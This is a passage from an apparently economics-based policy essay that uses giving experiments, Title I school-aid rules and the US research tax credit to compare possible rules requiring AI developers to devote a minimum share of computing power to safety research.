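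Random variation probably explains little of the decline in Brno. Abraham and colleagues asked 45 other people to make the same free choice twice. Of those who gave more than 10 percent the first time, 24 percent gave less the second time and 15 percent gave more. Of the comparable group in the main experiment, 34 percent gave less after the 10 percent minimum took effect and 4 percent gave more.

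Letting people choose the minimum made no clear difference to how much generous people cut back. Half of the Brno participants voted within their groups on which minimum to use, and the generous ones cut back about as much as generous people who had no vote. In a second experiment in Beijing, Kocher and colleagues let one randomly selected member of each group decide whether a minimum would apply. Generous people cut back less than in the first experiment, but the two experiments took place at different times and may have attracted different kinds of participants. Two thirds of participants preferred a minimum of 2 tokens to none, and 87.5 percent preferred a minimum of 7 to none.

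### The hidden cost of control

An employee who works hard without supervision may take offence when a manager sets a minimum. Falk and Kosfeld (2006) tested this with pairs of people in *The Hidden Costs of Control*. In each pair, an agent with 120 points decided how many to give to a principal, who received two points for each one given. The principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free, and agents stated in advance what they would give in each case.

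A purely selfish agent would give only the required minimum, or nothing if there were none, so the principal would always gain by setting a minimum. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the agent's group.

| Minimum the principal could set | Average gift when left free | Average gift when controlled |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 17.4 | 25.4 |

*Points out of 120.*

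The lowest minimum, 5 points, halved the average gift because it made selfish agents give only slightly more, while other agents cut their gifts by much more. With a minimum of 20, the extra points from selfish agents exceeded the cuts. A straight line between the results for 10 and 20 puts the break-even point at about 14 points, or roughly 12 percent of the agent's points. This estimate is rough because the agents who faced the minimum of 20 were also less generous when there was no minimum.

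Most agents who reacted badly described the minimum as a sign of distrust. To test this explanation, Kosfeld and Falk ran a version in which the rules of the experiment set the minimum of 10 and the principal had no say. Agents gave more than when the principal had chosen the same minimum. They seem to have objected to the principal's decision to control them rather than to the limit itself.

Later experiments found a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2012) repeated four times the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10, with a total of 476 participants. Many agents again gave less when controlled, but the drop was usually too small to make control a bad choice for the principal. Kocher and colleagues cite this result as a reason for caution about hidden costs. In another experiment, the hidden cost appeared when pairs had made informal agreements but disappeared when the minimum applied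 to both people.

### From students to companies

The hidden cost of control is probably a minor concern for a safety floor. A legislature that imposes the same floor on every developer does not single one out as untrustworthy, and the laboratory effect weakened when the minimum came from the rules or applied to both sides. A company's board also has to justify its spending to investors, so it is less free than a student to give up something useful out of annoyance. Individual researchers may react more like the agents in the experiments. Someone who joined a safety team out of conviction could lose enthusiasm and put in less effort if the work became a quota for auditors to check, and the share of computing power the developer devotes to safety would not reveal the change.

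Substitution may be stronger among companies than in a laboratory. Some students contributed more to the fund than was in their financial interest, perhaps because they enjoyed being generous. A company committee allocating computing power is more likely to ask whether another company has already published the answer. Crowding out could therefore exceed Andreoni's 71.5 percent for research that rivals can easily use. It should be much lower for work on a developer's own models, which rivals are less able to do. No experiment shows how much safety research falls into each category.

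None of these games includes commercial rivalry, so they can't show how far a minimum requirement for all developers would free a careful developer to do more safety research. The extra generosity of Andreoni's taxed students is the closest laboratory parallel, but they had only a few cents at stake, compared with billions of dollars in revenue for developers.

The experiments are also a poor guide to the size of a ceiling effect. In Brno, people who had voluntarily given more than the minimum cut back by about 6 to 9 percent once it was imposed, whereas generous Indian companies cut their giving by about 30 percent relative to exempt ones. Most of the experiments involved a single decision per minimum, while a law gives companies years to revise their budgets.

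An average across hundreds of students can also hide large differences between them. Apart from increases that the minimum required, only about 40 percent of participants in the first Beijing experiment gave the same amount with and without it. Some of the rest gave more and others gave less, so many of the changes cancelled out. With only five frontier developers, changes are much less likely to cancel out.

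## Rules that demand spending above a baseline

Some laws are meant to prevent crowding out by requiring people to spend more than they would have spent anyway. Nobody can observe what they would have spent, so the law has to use a measurable substitute, usually their own past spending. US federal aid to schools and the US tax credit for research both work this way, and in both cases the measure has been hard to choose.

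### Federal aid to schools with poor pupils

Title I of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act of 1965 gives school districts money based on how many poor children live there. It is the largest federal school programme and cost $19 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to *Supplanting or Supplementing?* (Lee, 2026). A district can easily defeat the grant's purpose by spending the money on things it already pays for and then cutting local taxes. *Do Federal Grants Boost School Spending?* (Gordon, 2003) cites a 1970 complaint that a New Mexico district was charging its arts and crafts classes to Title I on the grounds that they improved "small muscle" coordination.

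Districts must pass three tests to receive Title I money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2016). One, "comparability", requires schools that receive the money to get roughly the same locally funded services as schools that don't. The other two, "supplement, not supplant" and "maintenance of effort", deal more directly with whether the money adds to local spending or replaces it.

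Under "supplement, not supplant", federal money must add to state and local money, not replace it. Auditors used to look at individual purchases. If a district used Title I money to pay a reading teacher whom it had paid from local funds the year before, they presumed that it had broken the rule. Since a 2015 reform, a district has to show that it divides state and local money among schools without regard to whether they receive Title I money. For example, it could give every school one teacher per 25 pupils. This is much easier to check, but a district that cuts local funding equally for all its schools still passes.

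Maintenance of effort is meant to protect total spending. A district's state and local spending must be at least 90 percent of the previous year's, measured either in total or per pupil, whichever favors the district. If it falls short, the state cuts the district's grant in the same proportion, according to *Maintenance of Effort (MOE) Non-Regulatory Guidance*. The Oregon Department of Education's *ESSA Quick Reference Brief* (2024) adds that the cut applies only if the district also fell short in one of the previous five years.

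This penalty is tiny compared with what a district can save by underspending. Suppose a district spends $100 million of state and local money and receives $2 million from Title I. The next year it must spend at least $90 million but spends only $88.9 million, 1.2 percent below the minimum. It loses 1.2 percent of its grant, or $24,000, for underspending by $1.1 million. A district can avoid the penalty by cutting 10 percent every year, which would reduce its spending by 27 percent in three years.

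### How local revenue responded

Poor districts differ from rich ones in many ways, so comparing their budgets cannot isolate the effect of Title I. Gordon instead used changes in grants caused by census updates. The Title I formula relied on child poverty counts from the census, which the government updated only every ten years, so grants could jump suddenly although poverty changed gradually. In the 1993 school year, the formula switched from the 1980 census to the 1990 one. Gordon calculated how much the new counts alone would change the grant of each of 7,047 districts, and used the result as an instrument for the actual change.

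| Years after the new counts | Local revenue | State revenue | Total revenue | Spending on teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | −0.20 | +0.35 | +0.98 | +1.40 |
| Two | −0.95 | +0.47 | +0.54 | +0.96 |
| Three | −1.22 | +0.25 | −0.04 | +0.12 |

*Change in dollars for each extra dollar of Title I. Total revenue includes federal money.*

In the first year, almost all of the extra money stayed in school budgets. By the third year, local governments had cut their own contribution by more than the grant, and total revenue was no higher than it would have been without the increase.

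The fall in local revenue is better established than the exact change in total revenue. The 95 percent confidence interval for the third-year change in total revenue runs from a fall of about 96 cents to a rise of 88 cents, while the interval for local revenue runs from a fall of 55 cents to a fall of $1.88. Local revenue in districts that were about to gain had been rising in the year before the new counts. Gordon takes this as evidence that the later cuts did not continue an existing trend, although some of them may have been a return to normal.

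Districts could do all this and still pass the maintenance-of-effort test. Title I provided about 2 percent of the average district's spending, and a little under 10 percent in the 1 percent of districts that relied on it most. A district could therefore offset a new grant completely and still spend well over 90 percent of the previous year's amount, so stricter enforcement of the test would have made no difference.

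The result concerns changes to an established programme, and the original grants may have added more to spending. *Local Responses to Federal Grants* (Cascio, Gordon and Reber, 2013) found that the introduction of Title I raised school spending in the average southern district by 50 cents for each dollar granted. The increase was larger where districts were less able to cut local taxes.

Later rules seem to have changed what districts cut. Using data from 2008 to 2017, Lee compared districts just above and just below the 15 percent child poverty rate that qualifies a district for an additional Title I grant. Lee found no crowding out in revenue for day-to-day operations. But spending on buildings and other capital projects was 6 to 7 percent lower in the districts that qualified, mostly because they built less and issued less long-term debt.

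Lee points out that maintenance-of-effort rules and state funding formulas restrict operating budgets much more than capital budgets. Since 1999 the government has also updated its poverty estimates every year, which makes grants harder to predict. Because these changes happened over the same period, Lee cannot tell which of them protected operating budgets. Similarly, a rule protecting computing power for safety research could lead AI developers to cut safety staff instead.

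The federal tests remain in force. The education secretary can waive maintenance of effort only in exceptional circumstances or when a district's resources fall sharply, according to Education First's *ESEA Waivers 101* (2025). Iowa obtained more freedom over some federal school money in 2026, but both tests still apply there in full (Whiteboard Advisors, *Iowa Receives ESEA Flexibility*). The government did not approve Iowa's request for looser supplement-not-supplant tests in several smaller programmes (Center for Education Reform, *What We Know US DOE Grants First ESEA Waiver to Iowa*, 2026). Education Week (2026) reported that at least ten other states were seeking waivers of various kinds by May.

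### A tax credit with a moving base

A tax credit for all research mostly rewards work that companies would do anyway. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, gives the example of a company that would spend $1,000 on research without a credit and spends $1,100 with one. A 20 percent credit on the full $1,100 costs the government $220. If the credit applies only to spending above a base of $1,000, it costs $20 and gives the company the same reason to spend the extra $100. Dimos and colleagues also found that research tax credits work best when they reward only increases.

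When Congress created the US credit in 1981, it set the base at a company's average research spending over the previous three years. The credit was 25 percent of spending above that base. An extra dollar of research therefore earned 25 cents at once, but it also raised the base by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. The company then lost 8.3 cents of credit in each of those years. At 5 percent interest, the net value of the credit was:

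> 25 − 8.33 × (1/1.05 + 1/1.05² + 1/1.05³) = 25 − 22.7 = 2.3 cents

A credit with an official rate of 25 percent was worth only about 2.3 percent to a company that stayed moderately above its base. The credit worked like a loan, because the company would eventually lose all 25 cents it received for each extra dollar of spending and keep only the interest earned in the meantime.

For other companies the credit could be much better or much worse. The base also had to be at least half of the current year's spending, so a company that spent more than twice its base earned only 12.5 cents on an extra dollar.

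| Company's spending | Credit now | Later loss at 5 percent interest | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately above its base in all four years | 25 | 22.7 | 2.3 |
| Below its base now, moderately above it later | 0 | 22.7 | −22.7 |
| More than twice its base now, moderately above it later | 12.5 | 22.7 | −10.2 |
| Moderately above its base now, below it later | 25 | 0 | 25 |

*Cents per extra dollar of research, for a company that owes enough tax to use the credit.*

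The credit was most valuable to a company that planned to cut its research soon after. A company that was growing very fast, or recovering from a bad year, could lose by doing more research.

*R&D Tax Policy During the 1980s* (Hall 1993) used the accounts of about 1,000 manufacturers a year to calculate how much the US R&D tax credit was worth per additional dollar of research spending. The credit averaged only 2 to 5 percent of that dollar between 1981 and 1989, and each year 18 to 31 percent of the companies faced a negative rate.

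The credit may still have increased research. Hall estimated that companies responded strongly to the price of research and that the credit generated more research than it cost in tax. GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989), which assumed a weaker response to price, had estimated only $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research between 1981 and 1985, for $7 billion in lost tax. Both studies found that the moving base wasted much of the incentive.

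The moving base is an example of the ratchet effect, in which people hold back effort now because it would raise what is required of them later. The research credit had only a mild ratchet effect, because a company that fell below its base lost the credit but broke no law.

### A fixed base and its problems

In 1989 Congress replaced the moving average with a fixed period. From 1990 the base was the share of sales that a company had spent on research between 1984 and 1988, multiplied by its average sales over the previous four years. Suppose a company had spent 5 percent of its sales on research in that period and later had average sales of $2 billion. Its base was $100 million however much it spent on research that year, so doing more research no longer reduced its future credits.

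Hall found no companies with a negative rate after the change, and the average value of the credit rose to almost 8 percent. But the share of companies below their base, which earned no credit, rose from 25 percent in 1989 to 40 percent in 1991. In *Structural Change in the Research and Experimentation Tax Credit* (2011), Gupta, Schmidt and Hwang also found that fewer companies qualified overall, although more high-tech ones did. Research as a share of sales rose after the change by about 16 percent at the median high-tech company and 9 percent at the median company in other industries.

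The fixed base became less accurate every year. By 2005, 71 percent of the companies claiming the credit had grown so far beyond their 1980s research share that a rule set their base at half of their current spending. This halved their reward for an extra dollar of research, and more than half of the credit they received was for research they would have done anyway, according to GAO.

Companies also had to prove what they had spent on research in the 1980s, using the law's current definition of research. Many no longer had the records, or had since bought and sold divisions. Tax examiners disputed recent spending too, and for 2000 to 2003 they wanted to cut the credits claimed by a group of large corporations by 17 to 27 percent a year.

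In 2006 Congress added a simpler option with a base of half the average research spending of the previous three years. This solved the problem of old records but brought back the moving base. GAO calculated that the higher base in later years cut the value of the new credit from 9.1 to 4.6 percent. Congress made the research credit permanent in 2015, after 16 temporary extensions, and companies can still choose between two methods, according to the US Treasury Department.

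None of these changes gave Congress a base that was both accurate and safe from manipulation. A recent base is closer to what a company would do today, but the company can influence it. An older base avoids this problem but soon goes out of date. Old bases would be even less accurate in AI, where a company may be very different from what it was two years ago.

### Four rules for safety research

The three hypothetical developers from the start, A, B and C, illustrate how these lessons apply to a safety requirement. They are equal in size, and without a rule they would devote 2, 6 and 15 percent of their computing power to safety research.

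| Rule | Required shares for A, B and C | Effect of one more point by C in the year before the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Floor of 10 percent for everyone | 10, 10, 10 | None |
| No cuts below a developer's own past share | 2, 6, 15 | Raises C's requirement by 1 point |
| Floor at two thirds of the highest share | 10, 10, 10 | Raises everyone's requirement by two thirds of a point |
| Floor of 10 percent, with credit for work above it | 10, 10, 10 | None |

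*The rules based on past shares use the year before they take effect.*

**A uniform floor** pushes A and B to do more and leaves C free to fall to 10 percent. It puts C at no disadvantage for having led, except that C's research no longer sets it as far apart from the others. Because the floor does not depend on past shares, no developer can lower its own requirement by cutting back beforehand. But A and B have a reason to postpone safety experiments until the rule takes effect, when the work will count. If legislators plan to set the floor near the industry average, every developer also has a reason to keep its reported share low until the floor is set.

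**A rule against cutting below one's own past level** is maintenance of effort for AI developers. It prevents the ceiling effect but doesn't require anyone to do more. A can stay at 2 percent indefinitely, while C must stay at 15 percent, more than seven times A's share. C also has a strong reason to cut its share in the year before the rule, because doing so lowers its later requirement. If it cuts from 15 to 10 percent, the rule will require only 10. Adding a uniform floor of 10 percent would raise A and B to 10, but C would still have to spend 15 because it had spent more in the past.

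If the baseline is updated every year, developers always have an incentive to hold back. Suppose the law requires each developer to match the average share of computing power it gave to safety research over the previous three years. Adding one percentage point this year only would raise a developer's requirement by a third of a point in each of the next three years. In Gan's scenario, where computing power doubles every six months, one point of the total represents four times as much computing power after one year, 16 times after two and 64 times after three. The developer would therefore have to provide 28 times as much extra computing power over those three years as it added this year. Growth is unlikely to stay that fast for three years, and computing power will get cheaper, but a cautious finance department would still have a reason to refuse the increase.

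Writing the rule in amounts instead of shares would avoid this but make it almost useless. If C's total computing power quadrupled in a year, C could comply by doing the same amount of safety research as before, even though its share would fall from 15 percent to less than 4 percent. A tolerance like the one for school districts would weaken the rule even if it used shares. A developer allowed to fall to 90 percent of its previous year's share each year could go from 15 percent to below 10 percent in four years.

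**A floor that rises with the industry's best** makes A and B do more, and more again whenever C improves. This differs from the AI Futures Project's rising floor, which depends on how well the arrangement is working. C's requirement is always below what it already does, so leading costs it little directly. C may even have an extra reason to lead, because if it adds a point, A and B must each add two thirds of a point, for a total of 2.3 points. A developer that cares about the industry's total safety research would value that, and so would one that only wants to burden its rivals.

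But A and B would much prefer C to do less. In the year before the rule, they could press C to lower its share or informally agree with it on a lower one, which is easier in an industry of five companies than in one of five thousand. If C dropped to 9 percent, the floor would be 6 percent. A would rise to 6 percent, B would stay at 6, and the average would be 7 percent, less than the 7.7 percent without any rule. The highest share might also be a poor standard for the other companies. A small developer that used 60 percent of its computing power for safety research would set a floor of 40 percent for everyone. Basing the floor on the second-highest share would reduce this problem, but it would also weaken C's influence over its rivals.

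**Credit for work above the floor** gives every developer a reason to go beyond 10 percent. The credit could be a tax credit or looser limits on other activities. Rewarding C for the 5 points it already spends above the floor adds no research by itself, but it may keep C from cutting to 10 percent, since C would then lose the credit. In the year before the rule takes effect, all three developers have a reason to postpone safety work until it earns credit.

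The credit must use the common floor as its base. If the base were each developer's own past share, A could earn credit by rising from 2 to 12 percent while C earned nothing for staying at 15. Haykel's proposal to measure increases from the previous year would create a stronger ratchet than the 1981 credit did. At a 25 percent credit rate and 5 percent interest, an extra dollar of spending would earn a developer only 1.2 cents, because it would raise the next year's base by a full dollar. If the base were measured in dollars or computing time, a developer that quadrupled its computing power but kept its safety share at 5 percent would earn credit on three quarters of its safety research.

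Letting developers sell their credits would undo much of the gain. A and B need 12 more points between them to reach the floor. If they could buy C's 5 surplus points, they would have to add only 7. C would have done that research anyway, so the law would let existing research replace new research.

Any rule based on shares also needs to treat related companies as one. When Congress created the research credit, it combined the spending of companies under common control so that a group could not earn more credit by moving research from one subsidiary to another. An AI developer could similarly move its capability research to an affiliate and report that safety made up a high share of the research that remained.

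### Records from before the rule

Evaluating any of these rules requires records from before developers expected the rule. Suppose a legislature announces a uniform floor a year in advance, and C cuts its share from 15 to 10 percent during that year because it no longer expects credit for standing out. An evaluator whose records start after the cut will see C at 10 percent both before and after the rule takes effect, and will conclude that there was no ceiling effect. If A also postpones half of its safety work that year, its share will fall from 2 to 1 percent before rising to 10, and the evaluator will credit the law with a gain of 9 points instead of 8.

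The records should cover several years to show any trend. If C's share had risen from 9 to 12 to 15 percent in the three years before the announcement, holding it at 15 might be less than C would have done without the rule. Internal budgets and hiring plans from that time would help, because they record what the developer intended before it knew about the rule, although plans can change.

The 1980s research records show the risk of keeping only a final percentage. Legislators may later change the definition of safety research, and nobody can recalculate an old percentage under a new definition without the underlying data. Developers should therefore keep records of each large project, including its purpose, the people who worked on it, the computing time it used and whether the company published the results. Records of mixed projects should be detailed enough for an evaluator to reclassify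 them. Developers should also keep records of staff, salaries and operational safeguards, because the school districts in Lee's study cut the part of their budgets with the weakest rules.

Someone outside the company has to check that nothing is missing. Lifland proposes verified disclosures, which would provide this check, and he considers publishing them desirable but less essential than verifying them. An auditor could therefore keep the detailed records confidential to protect commercial secrets. The ratchet effect would remain if a regulator could later use the same records to set each developer's requirement. A legal promise to use the records only for evaluation would help if developers believed it.

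Developers may already expect a safety floor, since the AI Futures Project published its proposal in August 2026. Records from earlier years are therefore the most valuable, but a developer can lose them by deleting old usage logs. Requiring developers to keep those logs would cost very little and would not require prior agreement on what counts as safety research.
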